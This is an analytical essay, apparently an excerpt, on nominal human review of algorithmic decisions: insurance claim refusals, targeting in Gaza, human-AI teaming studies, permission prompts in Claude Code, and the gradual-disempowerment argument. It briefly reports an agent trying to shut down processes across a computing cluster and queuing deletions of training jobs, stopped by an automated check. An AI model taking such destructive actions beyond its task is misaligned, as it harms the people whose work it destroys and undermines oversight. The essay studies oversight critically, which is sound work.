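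Cigna also had a financial reason to keep the review short. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a refusal in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014, before adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, Cigna estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs, or roughly $135 per refusal. If ordinary review had cost $200 a claim, reviewing those refusals would have cost about $3.6 million, so they made financial sense only if the doctors spent almost no time on them.

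Cigna disputes the figure of 1.2 seconds, but the number of refusals also limits how long its doctors could have spent on each claim. The table shows this limit for three of them, supposing they worked eight hours every weekday for two months and did nothing else. The last column applies the workload formula, assuming that a claim takes five minutes to understand.

| Doctor | PxDx refusals in two months | Time available per claim | Share the doctor could decide |
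|---|---|---|---|
| A | 121,000 | Under 10 seconds | 3% |
| B | Over 80,000 | Under 15 seconds | 5% |
| C | Over 63,000 | Under 19 seconds | 6% |

Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say doctors rejected claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit by patients, the company said that PxDx speeds up payment of valid claims, and that doctors approved a refusal only after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. It added that doctors can work quickly because they rely on policies based on scientific evidence, and that they can reverse a refusal on appeal.

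A doctor could compare two codes in ten seconds. If the policy left nothing else to consider, the people who wrote the list made the real decision, and the doctor's signature added little. But some claims needed more thought. ProPublica reports that Nick van Terheyden's doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer later found the test medically necessary. The second doctor could consider the case individually and still reached a decision the outside reviewer disagreed with, so lack of time wasn't the only problem.

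Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal, so appeals would have corrected few mistakes. Its doctors received monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had handled PxDx cases. ProPublica doesn't describe any score for correctly stopping refusals.

The patients' lawsuit has produced a useful test of nominal involvement. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) held that an algorithm's decision doesn't meet this requirement just because "a medical director pushes the button". At this stage the judge had to assume the patients' allegations were true, so he did not decide what Cigna's doctors had done. He also dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits, and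 ruled that three of the six could not challenge PxDx because Cigna's evidence showed that their claims had not gone through it. In August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence, according to their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

### Drivers, jobseekers and students

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber in April 2023. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. The company said specialists on its risk team had reviewed the cases. The court found their involvement little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown that the employees were qualified to judge the cases, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deactivating them. Uber maintained that people had made the decisions, and a lower court had earlier accepted this.

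A conversation would have given Uber's specialists information that the software lacked, much as the phone call did for Allegheny County's staff. Without one, they could check whether the data fitted a pattern of fraud but were unlikely to learn of an innocent explanation. The ruling also put the burden on Uber to show that its reviewers did more than confirm the result.

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computerised questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. The labour ministry treated the software as an aid and left the final decision to a clerk, who could change the profile. But clerks did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group.

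The reasons reported for the lack of changes are more revealing than the lack itself, because the profiles might have been right. The reasons included too little time to consider each case, fear of how supervisors would react, and a belief that the software was objective. More time would have addressed only the first. Poland abandoned the profiling in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against how the government regulated the use of people's data.

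People can also have the expertise to find a problem but no power to fix it. In 2020, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS points out that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual used the algorithm. The advisers didn't approve individual grades, so they weren't in the loop, but having them there could still have led people to think they had more control than they did.

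### Twenty seconds per target

The most serious allegations of nominal review concern Israel's war in Gaza. For *"Lavender"* (2024), an investigation published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about the AI system in the title. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The officers said the main check was whether the target was a man, even though the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

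If that account is right, the check could reveal that the system had marked a woman by mistake, but not that it had marked the wrong man. The workload formula doesn't fully explain why the check was so short. The officer said he handled dozens of targets a day, but even 90 checks of 20 seconds each would take only half an hour. The officers also described pressure from their superiors to produce more targets, which would discourage careful checking even when there was time for it.

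The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said its information systems are only tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and military directives. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders can't inspect the records that would settle the dispute. A written duty to verify can also coexist with 20-second checks, so the rule doesn't show what analysts did.

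### Does requiring a human make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that policies requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found two problems. The evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies expect of them. The policies also make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, because the promise of a human check gives false reassurance. Agencies and software companies can then shift responsibility onto the staff who operate the system.

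Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. Htin draws a related conclusion from negligence law, that requiring people to do what they can't reliably do sets them up to break the law.

Green's first claim is arguably too general. Allegheny County's staff did resist wrong risk scores, so people can sometimes provide the protection that a policy promises. This weakens the case against human oversight in general, but not Green's demand for evidence, since an agency with reviewers like Allegheny's could provide that evidence.

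His second claim is harder to test. A survey of policies can show that they rely on human oversight, but not how many agencies would have given up their algorithms without it. Some might have automated the decisions completely. Cigna, for example, might have kept paying claims for the nerve test if the law had demanded a costly review it couldn't avoid, but it could have refused them automatically if the law had required no doctor at all.

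Johann Laux, who co-developed the distinction between constitutive and corrective roles, accepts that human overseers are often unreliable. His *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues for designing institutions on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, as democracies do with people in power. This would keep the human role but add checks on whoever fills it. Green's public review would need similar checks, because a legislature that knows less than the agency proposing an algorithm may approve whatever it receives, like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior.

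The lawsuits suggest another reason to keep the requirement, since without it the people affected could not argue that the human role was a sham. Cigna's patients could challenge PxDx because their plans promised a doctor's decision, and the Uber drivers could rely on the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions. But people can use these rights only if they find out how the organisation made its decision. One Cigna patient alleges that he learned about PxDx from ProPublica's article, five years after Cigna refused his claim, although his complaint also says that the refusal letter mentioned it.

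## When "augmentation" describes replacement

Companies that sell AI for work like claims review often say that it augments employees instead of replacing them. This can mean that the employee keeps her job, that she and the software do better together than either would alone, or that her judgment shapes what happens to each claim. The first can be true without the other two. The result is de facto replacement, in which the AI makes the decisions even though a person still holds the job or signs off on them.

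### One job before and after the software

Suppose the insurance employee used to assess 40 claims a day and got 90% of them right. The insurer then buys software that is right 97% of the time and gives her 400 recommendations a day to approve. She has no time to read the files, but she rejects 1% of the recommendations at random to avoid seeming idle. Almost all the recommendations she rejects will be correct.

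| Who decides | Correct decisions per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|
| The employee alone | 900 |
| The software alone | 970 |
| The employee and the software together | About 961 |

The employee still has her job, but she never forms a judgment of her own, and the pair does worse than the software alone. Their accuracy would be higher if she approved everything. The insurer can still truthfully say that accuracy rose from 90% to 96% when she started working with AI.

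If the employee and the software together did better than the software alone, the employee would have to be contributing something. But a person can also make outcomes worse, for example by overruling good recommendations.

Even the promise about jobs is limited, because an occupation can shrink without anyone losing a job. The employee now handles ten times as many claims, so the insurer could keep all its current staff but not replace those who leave. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use its model Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring.

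### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that augmentation matters because it preserves people's bargaining power. He distinguishes complements, which make each other more valuable, from substitutes, which can replace each other. A bulldozer complements its driver, and an employer will pay far more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. When AI lets people do things they couldn't do before, employers still need them, so they can insist on a share of the gains. They lose that bargaining power when AI copies what they already do.

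The argument depends on who holds the knowledge a business needs. An employer can't own what is in an employee's head. According to the theory of incomplete contracts, someone who controls an essential asset can demand higher pay and a voice in decisions. Once that knowledge is in a machine, the machine's owner can copy it and concentrate the power that comes with it. A government could still redistribute the wealth, but people the economy no longer needs would struggle to stop anyone from changing the terms. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because people without power have no way to improve their position.

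Keeping a job is therefore not enough, because the insurer now needs only the claims employee's signature and not her knowledge. If the law allows only a qualified person to refuse a claim, people with that qualification have some leverage as a group. But any of them can sign, so the insurer can replace any one employee, and the group would lose its leverage if the law were repealed.

Brynjolfsson also thinks companies have too much incentive to automate. Swapping a machine into an existing task is simpler than redesigning the work, and the US taxes wages more heavily than capital. An insurer may therefore choose the kind of software that weakens its staff even if another kind would create more value.

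*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) criticizes the distinction between automation and augmentation in *The Turing Trap* as "conceptually vague, empirically undertested". Brynjolfsson praises Amazon for reinventing the bookstore instead of giving existing shops robot cashiers, but *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* questions whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power. This is a good objection, because a technology can do a great deal for customers while leaving workers with little bargaining power. Brynjolfsson concedes in a note that distinguishing automation from augmentation can be "trickier in practice" than in theory.

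The same software can augment one person and replace another. If it really helps an employee judge 160 claims a day instead of 40, it augments her, but the insurer needs three fewer people unless the number of claims grows. Sometimes the work does grow, as it did when jet engines made pilots much more productive and demand for flights rose so much that the number of pilots increased. It also grew at Cigna, where cheaper review gave the company a reason to refuse claims it had previously found cheaper to pay, but its doctors spent only seconds on each extra refusal.

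### Do people and AI do better together?

The claim about performance is the easiest to test. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It uses "human augmentation" for a pair that beats the person alone, and "synergy" for a pair that beats both the person and the AI. The claims employee and her software would count as augmentation but not synergy under these definitions.

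The experiments measured performance differently, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results into Hedges' $g$, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, pairs beat people working alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better partner by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The table compares pairs with the better partner by type of experiment.

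| Experiments | Pair compared with the better partner ($g$) |
|---|---|
| Tasks that involved choosing among set options | −0.27 |
| Tasks that involved creating something | +0.19 |
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than the people | −0.54 |

The gain on creative tasks rests on only 34 results, so it could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant. The other two rows are more worrying for anyone who relies on a reviewer. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as the claims employee does. Adding the reviewer helped when people were better than the AI at the task, but a company usually automates a task because the AI is better at it.

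Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with two tasks from one study. Both tasks used the same interface and pool of participants, and the AI was equally accurate on both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The pair's score is the AI's score plus the errors people corrected, minus the errors they introduced. With hotel reviews, people introduced 4 more errors than they corrected in every 100 answers. With birds, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors. People's judgment affected the outcome in both tasks but improved it only for birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

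In October 2026 the same researchers published an update covering experiments with generative AI, almost all of them new. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked small samples of the agents' work. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report that human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 results from 420 papers, but fell short of the better partner by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the ranges overlap and the studies differ, so this isn't good evidence that pairs are getting worse.

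Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about one in 11, came with a measurement of the AI working alone. The other experiments can show that people do better with AI, but not whether the people added anything. A company that compares its staff's performance with and without AI has the same problem.

Human-AI pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task than when both made the same decision. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation. If dividing the work does improve results, an insurer might get more from an employee who phones patients for missing facts than from one who approves the software's conclusions.

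### When chess engines stopped needing help

Chess players have tested the performance claim for decades. In freestyle chess, a person may consult chess programs, called engines, during the game, and players call such a team a centaur. According to doc.surf, an amateur who was expert in chess software won the first freestyle tournament, which many people had expected grandmasters to dominate. *The Rise and Fall* quotes Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, as concluding that a weak player with a machine and "a better process" was superior to a very powerful machine alone. The humans contributed partly by steering games towards openings that suited them.

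As engines improved, the human partner had less to add. *AI in Chess* (2026), a secondary summary, dates the centaur era from 1998 to about 2014, though the end date is approximate. It puts the gap between the best engine and the best human at 820 points on the Elo scale, which chess uses to rate players. Under the Elo formula, the weaker player's expected score per game is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{820/400}} \approx 0.009,$$

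or about one win in 113 games. The comparison is rough because engines get their ratings mainly by playing each other. Still, when someone that much weaker overrules the engine's move, it will usually be a mistake.

People kept a role in correspondence chess, where players have days to choose a move and may use engines. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* says the engine doesn't do all the work, because people and engines research openings together. ChessBase is promoting a database of such games, so it has a reason to stress the human part. But the claim is plausible, since the person helps choose the direction of the game instead of checking the engine's moves one by one.

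Chess players also find out who won, so everyone could see when human help no longer led to wins. An insurer that never checks whether its claim decisions were correct could keep calling its employees and software a strong team for years after the employees had stopped helping.

### What the Anthropic Economic Index counts

It is harder to measure whether a person's judgment shapes the result. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, comes closest to doing this on a large scale. A language model sorts conversations into five patterns, which Anthropic groups as automation or augmentation. The descriptions below follow *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), which set out the method.

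| Pattern | What the person does | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a whole task with little interaction | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Mainly passes on feedback, such as an error message | Automation |
| Task iteration | Refines the AI's output over several rounds | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for explanation or understanding | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks the AI to check the person's own work | Augmentation |

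None of these patterns is a person checking the AI's work. "Validation" sounds like it but means the reverse.

Suppose the claims employee pastes a file into Claude, asks whether to pay, and copies the answer into a letter. That is directive use, so it counts as automation. If she also asks for an explanation and then copies the answer without thinking, the conversation may count as learning, and therefore as augmentation. If a colleague spends an hour judging the file herself and then has Claude write the letter, her conversation would count as automation. The index can't measure whether someone checked the claim or just approved Claude's answer, because the checking usually happens outside the conversation.

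The boundary between automation and augmentation is also unclear. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) counts a request to edit an email, followed by "make it more casual", as a feedback loop and therefore as automation. Another reader could reasonably call that refining the output and count it as augmentation.

Augmentation made up 56% of conversations in January 2025, fell below automation that August and recovered to 52% in November, according to the edition Anthropic (2026) published in January. Anthropic suggested that new features may have encouraged more "human-in-the-loop interactions". PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* goes further and describes the 52% as conversations in which users reviewed outputs and made final decisions, but the classifier doesn't measure whether users did either.

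Researchers who reuse the data can broaden the label further. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) labels each work task as augmentation or automation, depending on which group has more of the task's conversations. It labels "process data for analysis, using computers" as augmentation because 54% of those conversations were augmentation, although 42% were automation.

The June edition also measures involvement by the number of turns people take in a conversation. They took about 1.5 times as many in conversations linked to better-paid occupations as in those linked to the lowest-paid. Anthropic says this looks more like augmenting labour than displacing it, if people do remain involved in the most valuable tasks. But a turn can consist of just the word "continue", so taking more turns doesn't necessarily mean that people are judging the AI's work.

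The other measure is a 1-to-5 rating of how much Claude decides for itself, which is closer to measuring whose judgment shapes the result. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat for 26 of 31 kinds of output. A typical blog post or article took 13 rounds in chat but only one human prompt in Claude Code. These figures still don't establish who shaped the final text, because someone who gave only one prompt may have rewritten the post afterwards.

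### When failed review becomes a reason to remove the reviewer

A product can start as real augmentation and become replacement while its description stays the same. Early versions make frequent mistakes, so people check the output. As the product improves, people approve more and read less. Eventually somebody measures the reviewers' performance, finds that they catch few mistakes, and proposes removing them from the process.

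One finding counts against the idea that experience always leads to delegation. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that people who had used Claude for at least six months were more likely to refine its work, and less likely to hand over whole tasks, than newer users. Experience may not explain the difference, since early adopters may be different kinds of people and those who disliked the product will have left.

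Claude Code used to ask users to approve its actions by default. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default instead, citing its users' 97% approval rate and its testers' failure to catch most dangerous commands. In October it announced that the same default would come to most of its Claude apps. Vorwerck (2026) says in *Running auto mode in production*, a companion article from the company, that human oversight "becomes the bottleneck" when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default.

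The argument has a gap, because reviewers who catch little under one design might catch more under another. The maker chooses the design, including how often to interrupt people and how much to tell them. Hossain and colleagues found that volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw an agent's full log. Even a maker acting in good faith could therefore build an approval step that almost nobody could do well, measure the failure, and take it as proof that people aren't needed.

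Anthropic's case is better than that because it compared its testers with a specific replacement, which caught far more. Removing an approval that has become nominal sacrifices little protection and is more honest than keeping it for show. Users can also switch back to manual approval, and Claude Code switches back automatically if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

Removing the prompts does have a hidden drawback, because each refusal also shows the company what a person objected to. Anthropic tested its check partly on such refusals. With fewer refusals to learn from, it will be harder to discover when the check misses something people would have caught.

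### Judging plans and finished work instead

The best defence of dropping permission prompts is that it lets people focus on the decisions where they exercise judgment. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its permission prompts. A programmer who rejects a sound plan because she prefers a different design still changes what gets built.

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, describes a similar idea from cognitive systems engineering, which studies people working with automation. The idea is that automation changes what kind of work people do, not just how much.

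Vorwerck's interviews with customers include examples of engineers checking an AI's work. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes waiting for him in the morning. When Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he turns off the automatic mode and reads each review before it goes out. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks every action by hand when he works on live systems. Anthropic chose which customers to feature, so these examples show that people can work this way, but not that most do.

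Plans and finished work can also pile up. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical employees half the working week, leaving little time to judge it, let alone do anything else. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for people. A company that sees such a figure will be tempted to cut the remaining reviews.

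Anthropic's employees have responded by building tools to monitor their agents, and its hiring managers now put more weight on judgment. Such tools could help people find the few decisions that need human attention, but they could also give people a summary to approve without examining the decisions themselves.

People also can't tell much from a plan about what an agent will do when something goes wrong. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have cut short training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs, the chips used for AI. The automated check stopped it. A person who had approved the plan would probably have had no warning. People can therefore use plans to choose what an agent should do, but they need something else to stop harmful steps along the way. This would be the kind of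 division of labour that Vaccaro and colleagues associate with better results. It counts as augmentation only while people keep reading the plans. If they began approving 97% of plans without reading them, the argument for removing the prompts would apply to plans too.

### When makers mean it

Many makers who promise augmentation surely believe that is what their product is for, but they can still be wrong about how people use it. They may have watched careful people use an early version, or they may use the product carefully themselves. They are also offering something people want. When Anthropic asked users what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years, the most common theme was people working with AI and still finding their work meaningful.

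The evidence needed to show that an AI product augments workers rather than replacing them depends on what its maker promised. If the promise is about jobs, the number of posts is more informative than the number of layoffs, because a company can leave vacancies unfilled. If it is about performance, the maker needs to compare the results of people using the AI with those of the AI alone on the same cases. If it is about judgment, people's decisions should follow the facts of the case even when the AI's recommendation doesn't. Suppose several employees see the same claim, half with a recommendation to pay and half with a recommendation to refuse. If nearly all of them follow the recommendation they got, the software is making the decision.

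A sales contract may show as much as an experiment about whether reviewers will judge the AI's decisions. If the promised savings assume that each employee will approve 400 claims a day, and a claim takes 12 minutes to understand, the savings depend on reviewers not reading most of the files. The seller may not have done this calculation, but once it has, or once its own tests show that reviewers catch almost no errors, it can no longer honestly sell their approval as human judgment.

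## Does a nominal human role answer the disempowerment argument?

An insurer whose reviewers decide nothing may harm its own customers. If companies, governments and media organisations all worked that way, people in general could lose influence over their society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment in their 2025 paper of that title. In their account, organisations hand over work whenever AI does it better or more cheaply, so people could lose influence without the sudden takeover by a power-seeking system that many warnings about AI describe.

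### The argument step by step

Their reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human labour and thought. A government that needs workers to tax and soldiers to fight has a reason to keep them healthy and fairly content.
2. AI can replace a growing share of that labour and thought, and competition pushes organisations to let it.
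3. An organisation that no longer needs people loses this reason to serve them.
4. People's explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, weaken too. Workers without wages have less to spend, and politicians may come to rely on AI to tell them what the law is.
5. Losses in one area add to losses in others, because money shapes politics and culture, and culture shapes what people buy and vote for. The loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

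The answer depends largely on how far institutions serve people because they need them. Need can't be the only reason, since governments look after pensioners and severely disabled people. But pensioners have votes and working relatives, and it is hard to know how a government would behave if it needed almost nobody's work.

Someone who sells AI with a human in the loop could reply that the disempowerment argument doesn't apply, because an organisation that needs a person to approve each decision still depends on people. This assumes that needing someone's signature has the same effect as needing their labour and thought. Whether it does depends on how work gives people influence. People get pay and bargaining power from being needed, they can put their own values into the decisions they make, and they can stop something they think is wrong by refusing.

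### Being needed

Suppose an insurer handles 24,000 claims a day and the law requires a qualified person to sign each decision. The number of people the insurer needs depends on how long they spend on each claim. The table assumes an eight-hour workday. Its last row uses the average time that ProPublica reported for Cigna's doctors, a figure Cigna disputes.

| Time per claim | Claims per reviewer per day | Reviewers needed |
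|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 40 | 600 |
| 72 seconds | 400 | 60 |
| 1.2 seconds | 24,000 | 1 |

A rule about signatures can therefore preserve the role while nearly all the jobs disappear. The 60 reviewers in the middle row would still have some leverage. If they all stopped signing, the insurer couldn't lawfully decide any claims, so it would have to negotiate. But that leverage would depend on the law, and a costly strike would give the insurer more reason to lobby for repeal. Reviewers whose knowledge the insurer needed would still have leverage after a repeal. The others would have to defend the law through politics, where the disempowerment argument predicts that people like them will have less and less influence.

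Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that people can lose their wages and still have an income. If AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do, governments can tax those wages. Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people own much capital, so he expects a few people to hold economic power, rather than no one. A state payment could replace the claims employee's wage, but she would have nothing to withhold if the state decided to cut it.

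### Putting values into decisions

A reviewer who judges cases applies her own values. Virginia's judges, for example, kept treating young defendants more leniently than the risk scores suggested. When a reviewer approves everything, her values no longer affect the decision, but other people's still do. The insurer's managers chose what the software should treat as necessary care, and the software's makers chose how to train it. A few people's values then replace those of several hundred reviewers, without anyone announcing a change of policy. This can be an improvement if the reviewers were prejudiced or inconsistent.

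Even an attentive decision-maker can lose this kind of influence to whoever prepares the decision. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares AI systems with the officials who served Chinese emperors. The emperors had the final say but couldn't read everything a large empire produced. After a rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang court wanted to send military orders faster than the civil service could manage, so it used palace eunuchs as messengers. Over time, the eunuchs gained the power to speed up some reports and delay others. The reports that arrived first determined which problems the emperor treated as urgent, so the eunuchs didn't always need to falsify documents to influence him.

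Software that searches records, ranks them and drafts a recommendation is in a similar position. Niu argues that relying on it becomes rational when approving a polished draft takes less work than reconstructing the record behind it. The history illustrates how this can happen, but not how often it happens with AI.

Keeping people employed doesn't necessarily prevent disempowerment. Sharma, McCain and colleagues expect in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. (Two of the four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.) Such teams might win because they are faster, even if their work doesn't reflect the values that people working without AI would have expressed. Important work could then gradually stop reflecting human values even though every team still included a person.

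Patients also influence decisions through the reviewer. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that discussions of oversight focus too much on whoever operates the AI and too little on whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and reshape it. A patient who phones the insurer to explain her symptoms needs to reach someone who can change the decision. A nominal reviewer may listen to her, but her explanation won't affect the outcome.

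### Royal assent

A bill that the British Parliament has passed becomes law only when the monarch agrees, which puts the monarch in the loop for every Act. The monarch still has the right to refuse, but UK Parliament's *Royal Assent* describes agreement as a formality today. The House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders* dates the last refusal to 1708, when Queen Anne turned down a bill on the Scottish militia. Even then, according to The Globalist, she was doing what Parliament wanted, because it had changed its mind about the bill.

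Two neighbouring monarchies give some idea of what would happen if a monarch refused a law that Parliament wanted, which three centuries of approval can't show. In 1990 King Baudouin of Belgium refused to sign a law legalising abortion. He gave up the throne for two days while it went through, BioEdge reports. In 2008 his nephew, Grand Duke Henri of Luxembourg, said he would not approve a law allowing euthanasia. Luxembourg's parliament voted 56 to 0 to remove the need for his approval, leaving him only to proclaim laws, according to JURIST's *Luxembourg parliament limits monarch's legislative role* (2008).

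Neither man stopped the law. Time's *Luxembourg's Monarch Steps Back On Euthanasia Bill* reports that Henri himself asked Parliament to change the constitution, so he may have wanted only to keep his own name off the law. Most people would also prefer an elected parliament to win such a dispute. But the two cases suggest that a formal power to refuse may be lost the first time someone uses it against people who can abolish it. Power isn't always lost quietly, though, since English kings lost much of theirs through civil war and revolution.

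British monarchs have had more influence over bills before the final signature than through the signature itself. Under a separate rule, ministers seek the monarch's consent to bills that affect the Crown's property or interests. When the press reported that the Queen and Prince Charles had vetted more than 1,000 laws this way, the Palace answered that the monarch always consents if the government asks (Underwood, 2021). Yet in 1973 the Queen's lawyers lobbied ministers over a bill that would have revealed who owned shares in listed companies. The law that followed exempted shares owned by heads of state, according to Verfassungsblog (2021).

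The Conversation's *The queen's gambit* notes that a parliamentary committee found no evidence in 2014 that the consent process had ever altered legislation, and attributes the lack of evidence to the secrecy around the process. A monarch who approved every bill could therefore still have changed some of them. The Queen's lawyers saw drafts early and knew what she wanted, and ministers had reason to listen. By contrast, the claims employee sees a recommendation only when it is finished, and the engineers who built the software may never have heard of her.

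### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow. Relations with the United States were very tense, as *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes. The computer reported that the US had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Petrov told his commanders that it was a false alarm, and he was right.

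Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives his reasons. He expected a real attack to involve a barrage of missiles, because five could not have crippled the Soviet Union. He doubted the satellite-based warning system, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual.

It is uncertain how much depended on Petrov. His job was to report alarms, not to launch missiles, and his superiors might have shared his doubts. Radar would also have picked up any real missiles within minutes. Still, leaders who received a confirmed warning would have had very little time to check it before deciding whether to retaliate.

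Petrov and the British monarch would look much alike in a log of approvals, since both almost always let the system's output stand. But Petrov had evidence independent of the warning system. His superiors also did not want to start a nuclear war by mistake, so they had reason to welcome his report. The two monarchs, by contrast, were refusing laws that their parliaments wanted.

The claims employee's position depends on the kind of error she finds. Her manager may thank her for stopping a mistaken refusal that could lead to an expensive lawsuit, but if the refusal would quietly save the insurer money, he may send the file to somebody else.

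A person can also know that something is wrong but be too frightened to say so. Niu retells the story of Zhao Gao, a chancellor in ancient China, who brought a deer to court and called it a horse. Some officials agreed with him, and he later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer. Everyone could see the animal, so better information would not have helped. Employees who expect to be punished for overruling software face a milder version of the same problem.

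Rare refusals are valuable only if the person still has both the knowledge and the will when the moment comes. Suppose that occasions for refusing arise at random $r$ times a year on average, and that a reviewer loses the ability to refuse at a steady rate of $d$ a year. The chance that she still has it at the first occasion is

$$\frac{r}{r+d}.$$

If $d$ is 5%, the chance is about 95% when an occasion comes once a year, 40% when it comes once in 30 years, and 6% when it comes once in 300 years. The 5% is invented, but the formula shows why a reviewer who has never needed to refuse is hard to trust. Practice lowers $d$, and so does a manager who doesn't punish false alarms.

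Military AI could eliminate the chance to refuse. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will conclude that AI should replace human operators because it is faster and potentially cheaper. It raises the question of whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons can still leave room for human disobedience. If a warning system triggered a launch directly, an officer in Petrov's position could not stop it by reporting a false alarm.

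### How long each kind of influence lasts

| Person | Being needed | Values in the outcome | Refusal that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims employee who approves everything | Only while the law requires a signature | None | Only if she can still recognise a bad case and nobody reassigns it |
| British monarch | While the constitution requires assent | None through the signature, some through earlier consultation | Doubtful if Parliament insists |
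| Petrov | Yes, as a source of judgment | Yes | Yes, because his superiors wanted to avoid a mistake |

A nominal role therefore answers very little of the disempowerment argument. The reviewer's values stop affecting outcomes as soon as she stops judging, even though her job looks the same. Her pay can last as long as the law requires a reviewer, but fewer and fewer people may be paid to do the job. Her power to refuse can in principle last longest, but it is also the hardest to check, because a reviewer who could refuse and one who has lost the ability behave identically until something goes badly wrong.

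That last kind of influence is a good reason not to abolish every role with a high approval rate. According to the Institute for Government, constitutional scholars still debate whether a monarch could refuse a prime minister's request to dissolve Parliament, and generally accept that a refusal could happen only in exceptional circumstances. Such a power might matter once in several centuries, but its holder would have to recognize when to use it, and enough other people would have to accept the refusal.

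### Steering by goals and rules

People have always influenced decisions without judging each case. A parliament that changes what insurers must cover affects millions of claims without reading any of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to alter objectives, rules and authority. On this view, people in general could keep their power even if the claims employee approves decisions without judging them, as long as other people set the software's goals and can change them.

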